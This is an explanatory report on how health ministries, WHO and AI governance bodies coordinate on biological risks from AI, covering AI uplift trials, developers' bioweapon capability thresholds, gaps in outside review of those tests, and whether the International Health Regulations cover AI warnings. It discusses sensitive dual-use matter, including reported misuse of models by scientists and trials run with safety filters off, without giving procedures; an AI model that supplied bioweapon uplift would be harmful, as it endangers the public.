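# International coordination on biosecurity between health ministries and AI governance bodies

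## Which institutions deal with biological risk, and which deal with AI?

Governments watch for dangerous diseases through health ministries, public health agencies and the World Health Organization (WHO). Since 2023, some have also set up public bodies that test or regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Coordination on biosecurity broadly means that health institutions and AI bodies share what they know about biological dangers and act on it together, both within and across countries.

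Health agencies and AI governance bodies each have only part of the information needed to understand a biological risk that involves AI. Someone testing an AI model may find that it gives dangerous help with biology without any disease agency hearing about it. A disease agency may detect an unusual outbreak but know little about what current AI models can do.

A case close to the tester's came to light in September 2026. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published by Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, described five cases of researchers using the models for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts. It withheld the names of institutions and countries and did not claim that the scientists meant harm. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reported that the company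 could not tell whether the research was legitimate. In one case, Anthropic passed its findings to the affected AI laboratories and to "government authorities", which it did not name in its account of that case. An epidemiologist in one of the countries concerned could not tell from the published version that their country was involved.

Health officials work from different evidence. In 2023 the White House Situation Room notified Raj Panjabi, then the senior biosecurity official there, that H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. In *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) recalls that his team had already agreed that sustained spread from person to person would count as an emergency. The team and health officials compared figures from nearby emergency rooms with those of earlier years, found no unexpected rise,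 and advised against alerting the president. Emergency-room figures cannot show whether anyone was using an AI model to work on such a virus.

### Basic terms

Biosafety means measures against accidental infection or accidental release, chiefly in laboratories, such as handling samples inside a ventilated cabinet behind a glass screen. Biosecurity means measures against the theft, misuse or deliberate release of dangerous biological agents and the knowledge to make them, such as locking the laboratory freezer and recording who opens it. The two overlap in practice, and WHO's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) treats them as a continuum because training, stock lists and restricted access serve both purposes. Farming and environmental scientists use "biosecurity" to mean the control of invasive species and modified organisms, so a biosecurity office in an agriculture ministry may have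 a different job.

Dual-use research is meant to do good, but its results could also cause harm. It is often ordinary medicine. Scientists must grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on snake venom, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* points out. WHO prefers the term "high-consequence research" when the possible harm is severe.

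A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. The same model can plan a holiday and explain a virology paper. Developers train biological AI models on biological data, such as genetic or protein sequences, for the narrower purpose of predicting or designing biological parts. The best known is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence and which drug researchers use routinely. Oversight of the two differs because a company that runs a frontier model can usually monitor and close users' accounts, whereas many biological models come from university groups that let anyone download them.

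An AI warning is a report from a developer or AI institute that a model, or someone using one, poses a biological danger. It may come long before anyone is ill, and in most cases nobody will become ill at all.

### Health, AI and security bodies

Health ministries set policy. Public health agencies, such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), track infections and investigate outbreaks. WHO, the health agency of the United Nations, coordinates international help and receives official notifications from states under the International Health Regulations (IHR), the binding rules on health events that may cross borders. Its remit includes deliberate releases, and in a 2002 resolution its member states asked it to continue issuing guidance on public health measures against the deliberate use of biological and chemical agents. According to WHO's *Preparing and preventing epidemics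 and pandemics*, its Biosecurity and Health Security Protection unit now works on relations with the security sector and assesses what new technologies mean for health security.

Health bodies have also begun to discuss AI directly. In its *Statement on Importance of Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), the biosafety and biosecurity group of the Global Health Security Agenda, a partnership of governments and organisations, called it imperative to understand and reduce the biological risks of AI. Such a statement does not give health officials access to AI models or their test results.

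The AI group consists of AI institutes, regulators and developers. AI institutes are government bodies that test advanced models. The largest is probably the UK AI Security Institute, with roughly 100 staff and £360 million of public money, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026); its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was to receive about $10 million in 2026. The British institute studies chemical and biological weapons among other risks, and it has found serious safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. But it has no regulatory power, and the companies do not tell it how they train their models. One regulator is the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, which supervises the providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

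AI developers are closest to the evidence because they can see suspicious use of their own services as it happens, but they have rarely made that evidence public. When Anthropic published five cases of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons, it believed they were the first such evidence from any private company. The larger developers also exchange views on safeguards through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

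The security group includes foreign and defence ministries, intelligence services and the police. Foreign ministries usually represent their states under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Intelligence services and the police look for people who might carry out an attack. WHO's *Preparedness for the deliberate use of biological agents* (2002), a booklet for governments, leaves that work entirely to them, stating that judging how likely an attack is, and with which agent, "is not a public health function".

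This division of labour is one reason security officials so often act as intermediaries between the people who test AI and the people who treat disease. Governments tend to treat information that a model could help someone make a weapon as intelligence, and they restrict access to it. The British institute works with the country's national security agencies and shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Its interim director in spring 2026 came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Developers have promised to inform governments without specifying which agency they will tell. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) quotes one developer's voluntary commitment to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity", which could be a health agency but does not have to be.

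Much the same groups write the rules for AI and biotechnology. According to a commentary in Think Global Health, national security agencies and technology regulators were drafting them, while WHO gave technical input but had no vote. The commentary was a call for a larger role for public health, which may have influenced its account.

Health bodies have their own reason to keep some distance. WHO holds that strict political neutrality encourages countries to report outbreaks frankly, and a government that suspected WHO of collecting intelligence might report less, or later. Differences in vocabulary also make cooperation harder. Epidemiologists use "surveillance" to mean the routine monitoring of disease, while intelligence officers use it to mean watching people. Epidemiologists use "verification" to mean confirming an outbreak and its cause, while arms-control diplomats use it to mean checking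 that states keep a treaty.

A health ministry may therefore learn of an AI warning late, or without the details it needs, or never. Because most such messages are secret, outsiders cannot count how often this happens. The separation is stricter in some countries than in others. WHO's *Malaysia advances responsible use of life sciences through national RULS workshop* describes how Malaysia brought public health authorities, researchers, regulators and defence officials together on dual-use research. In the United States, by contrast, even the older biological work is divided. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that duties for biosafety, biosecurity and biodefence span several departments and agencies and need more coordination.

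The table sets out the usual position of each group. National arrangements vary.

| Group | What it can observe | What it can order | Whom it normally tells | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health: ministries, public health agencies, WHO | Patients, laboratory results, unusual clusters of disease | National authorities can order measures such as isolation; WHO can only advise states | Doctors, their own government and, for events that may cross borders, WHO | Results of model tests and signs of misuse; often, early notice of an outbreak |
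| AI: institutes, regulators, developers | What models can do in tests; developers also see suspicious use | Developers can block requests and close accounts; regulators can demand information and changes; the UK institute can order nothing | The developer of the model, other developers, selected government agencies | Disease data; any view of the laboratory in which a user works |
| Security: foreign and defence ministries, intelligence services, police | Intelligence on states and groups; forensic evidence | Searches, arrests, export controls | Heads of government, allied governments | Direct sight of the first patients; freedom to pass on secret material |

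### Natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks

An outbreak can begin naturally, by accident or through a deliberate attack. The Cambodian infections of 2023 were natural, as far as anyone knows. The last confirmed cases of smallpox, in 1978, came from an outbreak associated with a laboratory. In 2001 somebody sent anthrax through the US post, infecting 22 people, five of whom died, and doctors prescribed antibiotics to more than 32,000 people. AI doesn't add another category, because an outbreak of a pathogen made with a model's help would still be either an accident or an attack. The patients would also look the same to the doctors who admitted them.

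Doctors will seldom know the cause of an outbreak at first. After a covert release, days or weeks may pass before patients appear with unusual symptoms, so hospital staff are usually the first to respond. In 2002, WHO advised treating every outbreak as natural until someone shows otherwise. Whatever the origin, staff have little time to identify the agent, treat the sick and stop further spread, and investigators begin with much the same laboratory and field methods. Arguing about blame in the first days would take people away from that work without changing what patients need.

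For the same reason, WHO advised most countries against a special unit for biological attacks. The unit's members would get too little practice, many countries could not justify the cost, and a central team would arrive later than the local health service.

Routine work on natural disease also lets epidemiologists notice suspicious cases. They know where and in which season a disease normally occurs and whom it normally affects, so a case that fits none of these patterns stands out. This method depends on good records, and it is slow. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center note that public health systems often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread.

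The response to an outbreak changes once someone suspects it was deliberate. Police then need evidence that will stand up in court, which may include clinical samples that a laboratory would normally use up in testing. Georgetown University's research project *Responding to Deliberate Biological Events* warns that the criminal nature of such an event may hinder or alter standard outbreak work. WHO coordinates the international health response when states ask for help, but it has no mandate to lead or join an investigation into a possible attack, according to its *Deliberate events* (2024). It may support those who do, such as the investigators whom the UN Secretary-General can send when a state alleges the use of biological weapons.

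### Four meanings of "coordination"

Officials use the word "coordination" for at least four activities, which differ a good deal in what they demand of the people involved.

*Sharing information* is the least demanding form of coordination. One body tells another what it has found, as Anthropic did when it passed findings to other laboratories and to unnamed authorities. The recipient need not agree with the finding or act on it. The sender still has to decide how much to reveal, because a detailed account of a biological danger can itself be dangerous and may expose a source or a customer.

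In a *joint assessment*, people with different expertise examine the same evidence and judge it together. A developer can read what a user wrote but may not know whether the research is legitimate, and a virologist who could often judge that has not seen the exchange. Anthropic did something similar informally. Volz reported that before it published its report, the company showed the text to Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who had briefly directed the CDC, and Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense. Both had left office by then, so their review did not bind any government.

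*Common rules* settle in advance what counts as a danger, who must report it and what follows. Panjabi's test for H5N1 was a rule of this kind within one government, because it tied a decision to an observable event. He argues that officials have not done the same for AI and biology, so no particular response follows when a model reaches a worrying level of ability. Agreeing on rules across institutions is slower. The UN Biorisk Working Group, which WHO leads jointly with the UN's disarmament office, brings together 30 organisations to harmonise policy and technical expertise on biological risks. A body can do this well and still lack the means to pass on an urgent message overnight.

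*Joint response* means acting at the same time on the same danger. A developer might close an account while the police look for its owner and a health agency asks hospitals to watch for certain symptoms. For the medical part, governments already have standing arrangements, including the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network, through which WHO can call on outside experts. Hanfling and Tewell argue in the German Marshall Fund's *Operational Biosecurity Diplomacy* that the world doesn't need more biosecurity institutions, and that the difficulty is connecting the existing ones quickly enough. The networks they name developed to deal with outbreaks, but an AI warning may arrive when there is no outbreak.

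## How much does AI change biological risk?

A health ministry that receives an AI warning while nobody is ill has to judge how much an AI model could help someone cause an outbreak. Published evidence only partly answers this. In the largest laboratory trial so far, models from mid-2025 gave beginners modest help at most. Models from 2026 do much better on computer-based tests, and one leading developer treats its own as able to help people with basic training make known weapons. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of these newer models.

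### What AI could make easier

Deliberately causing an outbreak requires knowledge, hands-on skill and materials. A new agent also requires a design. General-purpose models and biological AI models help with different requirements.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that general-purpose AI models let novices find information and adapt it to their own case faster than internet searches do. The models can also supply some tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually gain only by working in a laboratory. In one study that the report cites, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. However, the study tested only answers to questions, and a person would still have to carry out the advice.

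Biological AI models produce designs, such as a protein with a particular property. Many of these designs fail when researchers make them, but testing a batch is still much faster than working out each design by hand. Researchers have used a biological model to generate from scratch a significantly modified virus that infects bacteria, not people. The *International AI Safety Report* describes this as the first generative design on the scale of a whole genome. The work shows that a model can design a complete viral genome that functions, but it doesn't show how well the approach would work for viruses that infect humans. According to the report, some models can also generate designs for pathogens more harmful than their natural equivalents. Treaties and national laws make it difficult for researchers to test whether harmful designs would work.

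One survey cited in the report rated 23% of the best-performing biological tools as having high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, and nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. Another survey found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards.

The two kinds of model are also starting to be used together. An AI agent is a general-purpose model that plans a task and carries out its steps with little supervision, using other software as needed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) focuses on this combination because an agent may be able to run design software that its user could not. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) tested agents on three computer-based tasks requiring both biology and programming. Every agent did better than the median human expert on all three. In three follow-up experiments,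 a laboratory robot running instructions from OpenAI's o4-mini-high correctly assembled pieces of DNA. Such a robot could replace some manual skill for people who have one.

| Barrier | General-purpose models | Biological AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Lower it most, by explaining and answering follow-up questions | Lower it little; users must already know what to ask for |
| Hands-on skill | May lower it by troubleshooting; the user still does the work | Leave it standing |
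| Materials and equipment | Can advise but cannot supply anything; makers of synthetic DNA may still refuse an order | Leave it standing |
| Design of something new | Help mainly by operating design software | Lower it most; somebody still has to make and test the result |

### The laboratory trial

Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with the tools they had before. To measure it, they give some people a model, withhold it from others and compare the two groups. Most of these studies have tested only written plans, because laboratory work is slow and expensive.

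Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) made the comparison in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (LLMs, or large language models, are the models behind chatbots.) They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. The organisers gave them an equipped laboratory, safety training and a list of goals, but no instructions for reaching those goals.

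The five tasks simulated the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus from gene therapy. Three of them were the core steps: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. This is a null result, meaning that a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

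This result leaves open whether AI made a difference. Only nine people finished, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a large drop in success to more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The work proved much harder, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

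The trial is more informative about very large effects. Outside forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to finish, but only 4 of its 77 members (about 5%) did, even though the organisers had supplied the materials and equipment, simplified some of the tasks and switched off the models' safety filters. The models of mid-2025 did not enable a typical beginner to complete this work in eight weeks, regardless of how they performed in written examinations.

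In a further analysis that pooled all five tasks, the researchers estimated that a beginner with AI was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as one without it. Their statistical model gave a 95% probability that the true ratio lay between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and a probability of about 85% that AI helped at all. They devised this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the main comparison. Multiplying 1.42 by itself for each task in a chain would overstate the gain, because the same analysis estimated a ratio of only 1.32 for the whole core sequence.

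In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, about six days sooner than the internet group, of whom 55.3% succeeded. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. AI helped much less with assembling DNA, where the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what proper technique looks like.

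The figures are easier to trust because the team registered its main comparison in advance and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The developers' own Frontier Model Forum was one of the funders. It had a representative on the advisory board and advised on the design, but had no authority over it.

The main difficulty is the age of the models tested. Most participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available to them only in August 2025. Developers have since replaced all of these. The participants were also inexpert users, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

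### What tests of newer models add

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published by the AI developer in November, describes the newest human trial. Participants wrote plans for making a dangerous virus with help from either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3, but did no laboratory work. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help. The trial cannot support a conclusion that strong, because the sample was small and one participant's result was far out of line with the rest. The company has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

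Results from computer-based work have changed considerably in a short time. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, describes two early studies that found little effect. OpenAI tested 100 people and found at most a mild, statistically insignificant gain from GPT-4, and the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI. The review also covers a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. That figure and Hong's 1.42 measure different things, but the contrast is consistent with AI helping much more with analysis on a screen than with laboratory work.

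SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological dangers, combines several such tests into one score. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* shows that score rising clearly over successive generations of models. Some newer models score lower than their predecessors, but only because their developers have trained or equipped them to refuse risky questions. The score therefore depends on both a model's ability and how often it refuses, and may understate the ability of a model whose safeguards have failed.

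Developers use tests like these to decide how tightly to guard a model. OpenAI's "High" level covers models that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm". According to the *International AI Safety Report*, the company applied it to GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent in 2025 as a precaution, while acknowledging that it lacked definitive evidence. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early-warning alert under Google DeepMind's own rules. In each case the developer could not rule out a danger, which is a weaker finding than demonstrating one.

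Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create, obtain and deploy a known weapon. CB-2 concerns novel weapons and the rare expertise needed to develop them. In *Claude Fable 5*, its June 2026 system card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model), Anthropic placed its strongest models above CB-1 and below CB-2. It called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

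Less powerful models have followed. Also in June, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5 would give limited help to people otherwise unable to make such weapons. By the time of Claude Sonnet 5.5, the company was treating that line of models as having CB-1 capabilities too, according to its *Transparency Hub*. Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5 as on Fable 5.

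The thresholds can change. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the CB-2 threshold once covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic's models may already help attackers significantly while remaining below the new threshold. A ministry comparing findings from different months would need to check which wording applied to each.

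### Who can check the findings

AI developers choose and run most tests of their models' biological risk. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reviewed published model documents and found that automatically marked question-and-answer tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Outsiders can compare scores from these tests, but they can rarely compare the judgements of experts hired by developers, because the published accounts leave out most of what the experts saw.

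Anthropic relied heavily on experts when it assessed the chemical and biological risk of Claude Mythos 5.1. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed from the public evidence that the model probably did not cross the CB-2 threshold. It also estimated that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the key exercises, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. In one automated test, it estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score might understate its ability. It found no sign that Anthropic had let any third party check the chemical and biological findings before release, although outsiders had examined the model for other risks.

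The review suggests an arrangement that SecureBio described in a report on a recent Anthropic risk report. An outside assessor would see all the unpublished data behind a finding, ask the company follow-up questions and then publish a conclusion. SecureBio's *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* commits the organisation to requesting versions of a model without safety filters and to refusing any payment that depends on the result. Developers may have confidential business information removed from its reports, but not unfavourable findings. SecureBio accepts money from some companies to cover testing costs, and it discloses this.

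No general rule requires developers to accept that kind of scrutiny. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has allowed the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an outside review of risk reports since April 2026, but The Next Web reported that the trust had not done so. The Belfer Center describes developers' own frameworks as useful but unstandardised and vulnerable to competitive pressure. Government institutes could provide an independent view, but much of the British institute's work is not public.

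### The dispute over the size of the risk

Sceptics argue that the hardest parts of making a weapon are physical. The *International AI Safety Report* summarises their argument that a novice must still acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out complex procedures. The Hong trial is good evidence for this view, because most participants failed at the procedures even though the organisers had provided the equipment and materials.

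The risk also depends on how many people would try to cause an outbreak. Few people want to, and fewer still have the training, laboratory and patience to do it. The anthrax letters of 2001 are still a familiar example partly because there have been so few others. If hardly anybody makes a serious attempt, AI help with one laboratory task changes the total risk very little.

Those who are more worried reply that most of this evidence concerns beginners. A trained scientist already has bench skills and perhaps a laboratory, and may lack only knowledge of a neighbouring field. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that AI could help such people gain that knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, experts remain divided over whether AI mainly enables novices or makes people with existing expertise more efficient. A null result among undergraduates provides little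 evidence about the second possibility.

The people involved in the misuse cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 were working scientists. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reported that the company had also found about 35 separate research efforts with potentially worrying features in 30 days of activity. According to Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons*, Google disclosed that someone had asked its Gemini model for a complete guide to making weaponised agents. Andrew Weber, who reviewed Anthropic's text before publication, told Volz that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models.

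In CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, Anthropic said the cases were evidence of what its models could do, but could not show that anybody would use that ability to develop a weapon. The cases also lack a comparison group, so nobody knows what these scientists would have achieved without AI. They do show that trained people bring such work to commercial models. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), none of the biological cases involved the company's most capable models.

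Another reply is that AI has advanced since the Hong trial, which took place before the models that Anthropic now places above CB-1 existed. Agents that operate laboratory robots could also weaken the argument from manual skill. Expert opinion has shifted too. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an April 2026 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, who warned that frontier models were lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. This warning reflects the scientists' judgment rather than a measurement.

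The present evidence favours the sceptics on untrained people working alone with 2025 models, but neither side has much data on trained people using 2026 models. Ministries would learn more from a laboratory trial with current models and participants who already had some bench experience than from another written examination. Such trials are hard to run because researchers who study how AI helps people make real weapons may break national security laws or the weapons treaties. They have to use harmless substitutes, and then argue about how closely these resemble the real thing.

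### Gains for defence

The AI abilities that cause concern are also useful against disease. The *International AI Safety Report* forecasts that AI will speed up drug discovery and improve diagnosis. Biological models can predict how a pathogen will behave and design parts of a treatment. Specialised research agents have already rediscovered scientific findings that human researchers had not yet published. Because safeguards on models are imperfect, using AI to detect pathogens and develop vaccines and drugs is likely to be a key means of protection, according to the report.

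Defenders face physical limits too. A model may shorten the search for a vaccine candidate from months to days, but somebody still has to test it in people, manufacture it and deliver it. Surveillance software can detect an unusual pattern only if clinics have taken samples and sent in the results. Countries with good laboratories and factories will therefore gain most from AI, and those without them may gain very little.

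Tighter safeguards can also hinder defensive work. Anthropic restricts Fable 5's answers to a wide range of dual-use questions, and some of the people who ask them are developing vaccines. The Next Web noted that the company had loosened its biological safeguards on one public model during 2026. Nobody has measured whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and the answer probably differs between well-equipped and poor countries.

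### What a health ministry can infer

A ministry cannot turn the trial's figure of 1.42 into a forecast of outbreaks. The expected number of deliberate outbreaks in a year is the number of serious attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. Hong and colleagues measured one part of that chance, for one kind of person, using models that are now old. No public source gives a reliable number of attempts. A planner who wants a budget figure would do better to test the budget against several assumptions, including that AI makes no difference.

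This uncertainty favours spending on measures that would be worthwhile anyway. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions reducing the spread of infection indoors, developing antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, and extending disease surveillance to detect unfamiliar threats and deliberate attacks. All of these would help in a natural epidemic, so a health ministry could justify them even to a finance minister who thought the danger from AI was exaggerated.

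Laboratory controls deserve more attention too. If AI lowers the knowledge barrier but leaves the skill and materials barriers largely in place, much of the remaining protection depends on who can enter a laboratory, what it stores and who can order synthetic DNA. Many health ministries already license or inspect laboratories. The September cases suggest that ministries should plan for risks from trained staff with legitimate access, as well as from the untrained outsiders studied in most AI experiments.

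When officials receive an AI warning, they will need to know what kind of finding prompted it. A developer's statement that a new model has crossed a threshold describes an ability that many users will share. It gives hospitals nothing specific to look for, and by itself would hardly justify putting them on alert. A report about one user who has a laboratory and has asked for specific help is much closer to an ordinary public health lead. In either case, the ministry should ask whether the tests were done in a laboratory or on a computer, whether the model's safeguards were on, what the results were compared with, and whether anyone outside the company had seen the data.

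A ministry should date its conclusions, whatever they are. Anthropic's assessment of its Sonnet models went from limited help to CB-1 within a few months, while the Hong trial was published about six months after its last laboratory session. An annual review of the AI assumptions in a pandemic plan would probably be too slow. A ministry could instead review them whenever a major developer or an AI institute changes its assessment.

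## Would the International Health Regulations catch a threat that comes from AI?

The International Health Regulations (IHR) would apply to an outbreak that somebody caused with an AI model's help, as they do to any other outbreak. But governments probably have no duty to report an AI warning that arrives before anyone is ill. This largely depends on whether the warning counts as an "event", because almost every reporting duty in the IHR concerns events.

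### From the first patient to the declaration

WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the current rules, under which detection begins locally. Health workers must be able to notice illness or death above the normal level for the place and time of year, and must report what they know immediately. Officials at the next level, such as a province, confirm the report and send it to the national level if it is urgent, for example because the event has a serious effect on public health or is unusual and could easily spread.

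National officials then have 48 hours to assess the report. They use a decision instrument in Annex 2, which consists of four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A state that answers yes to any two of the questions must notify WHO. It must also report a single case of smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, or SARS, regardless of the answers.

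Article 6 gives the state 24 hours after the assessment to notify WHO through its National IHR Focal Point, the office that WHO must be able to reach at any hour. The Focal Point also collects information from hospitals, public health services and other government departments. After the first notification, the state must keep sending WHO what it knows, including laboratory results, the source of the risk, and the number of cases and deaths.

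WHO can also act on reports from other sources, such as a doctor or a newspaper. Article 9 requires it to ask the state concerned to confirm such a report before acting on it. Under Article 10, the state then has 24 hours to reply and provide the public health information it has. If the state refuses WHO's offer to assess the danger together, WHO should tell other governments what it knows when the risk is large enough to justify this.

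States have a more limited duty to report dangers abroad. Article 9 requires them, as far as practicable, to tell WHO within 24 hours about a risk outside their territory that could spread disease internationally. It applies when the evidence is infected people, disease-carrying organisms such as mosquitoes, or contaminated goods that have crossed a border.

The WHO Director-General decides whether an event is a public health emergency of international concern. To qualify, the event must be extraordinary, endanger other states through the spread of disease, and potentially need a coordinated international response. The Director-General first consults the state where the event is happening. If they agree that it is an emergency, the Director-General asks a committee of outside experts what measures to recommend. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether the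 event is an emergency, but the Director-General makes the final decision.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Assess an urgent report | National authorities | 48 hours |
| Notify WHO (Article 6) | The state, through its Focal Point | 24 hours after the assessment |
| Report a risk found abroad (Article 9) | Any state with the evidence | 24 hours, as far as practicable |
| Answer a request from WHO (Article 10) | The state where the event may be happening | 24 hours |
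| Agree on whether there is an emergency (Article 12) | The Director-General and the state | 48 hours, after which the committee advises |
| Renew temporary recommendations (Article 15) | The Director-General | Every three months, or they lapse |

The reporting deadlines start from a report, an assessment or a request, not from the first infection, so a disease that nobody has recognised can circulate for weeks before any deadline applies.

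### Outbreaks of any origin

The IHR define disease as an illness that could seriously harm people, "irrespective of origin or source". The original version, WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), uses the same words, so governments accepted long ago that the rules cover accidents and attacks. Under Article 7, which repeats the phrase, a state must give WHO all relevant public health information if it has evidence of an unexpected or unusual public health event that could become an international emergency.

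A government that suspects an attack therefore cannot wait for the police to finish investigating before it notifies WHO. But it probably doesn't have to share everything the police find. Articles 6 and 7 cover *public health* information, and the IHR definition of a health measure excludes law enforcement and security measures. WHO could expect to receive details of symptoms, laboratory results and the likely source. It would find it harder to demand a suspect's conversations with an AI model, unless they showed something doctors needed to know, such as which virus the suspect had tried to make.

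### An unexplained cluster in a hospital

Suppose a hospital admits nine people with severe pneumonia in one week. Two are nurses, and every test for a known cause comes back negative. Somebody modified a virus with an AI model's help, but the hospital has no way of knowing this.

The illness is not one of the four diseases that states must always report, but Annex 2 lists clusters of severe acute respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause among the events that states must assess. The effect on public health counts as serious because the annex gives infections among health staff as an example of high impact. The event also counts as unusual because the annex gives an unknown agent as an example. With a positive answer to both of these questions, the state must notify WHO, even if its officials don't yet know whether the disease will cross a border or whether airlines will cancel flights.

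If the hospital's report reaches the national authorities on a Monday morning, they must complete the assessment by Wednesday morning and notify WHO by Thursday morning. The procedure works even if nobody knows about the AI model. Its weak point is detection, before any report is made. Nine cases of pneumonia in a busy hospital may not look like a cluster, particularly if different doctors treat them, and nine cases spread across five hospitals would be even harder to notice.

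### A dangerous model and no patients

Suppose a government's AI institute finds that a new model gives serious help in making a dangerous pathogen. The developer has already released the model. Nobody is ill, and there is no sign that anyone has tried to use it this way.

Article 1 defines an event as "a manifestation of disease or an occurrence that creates a potential for disease". The institute's finding is not a manifestation of disease, so there is an event only if the release of the model is an occurrence that creates a potential for disease.

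There is a reasonable case that releasing the model counts as an event under the IHR. The second half of the definition would be pointless if somebody always had to be ill first. A broken freezer full of dangerous samples would presumably count before anyone was infected, and Annex 2 mentions events that pose a significant risk even when there are few or no human cases. Releasing the model is an occurrence in the ordinary sense, and it makes a deliberate outbreak easier to cause. It should not matter that the danger began in a data centre, because the IHR apply regardless of a disease's origin.

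The case against counting a model's release as an event is stronger. A model cannot infect anyone, and the physical barriers to making a pathogen would remain. If knowledge alone were enough, a virology textbook or degree course might also count as an event. The rest of the IHR assumes something physical. Annex 2 begins with events that the national surveillance system has detected, and the follow-up details in Article 6 include laboratory results, cases and deaths, which the AI institute would not have. Article 6 also covers only events within a state's own territory. A model may run on servers in several countries and answer users in many more, so it is hard to say where its release takes place.

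If the finding counts as an event, the government must assess it under Annex 2. The potential effect is serious and the source is unusual, and these two positive answers would require the government to notify WHO within 24 hours. The AI institute would need to know whom to call at the Focal Point. WHO could not normally share the notification widely with other states until it had declared an emergency or confirmed international spread, or another exception applied. It could, however, confidentially send all states the information they needed to respond. These limits on sharing would be useful for a finding that might itself help an attacker.

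WHO might then receive many such notifications. Anthropic alone has placed several models above its CB-1 threshold, and other developers release models almost every month. WHO's outbreak staff could not test the models and would have little to recommend. The findings would also become less unusual over time, and without a pathogen, a government would struggle to answer yes to the question about international spread. Governments might therefore stop notifying WHO just as dangerous models became common. WHO would be unlikely to declare an emergency at any stage, because a declaration requires a risk to other states from the spread of disease.

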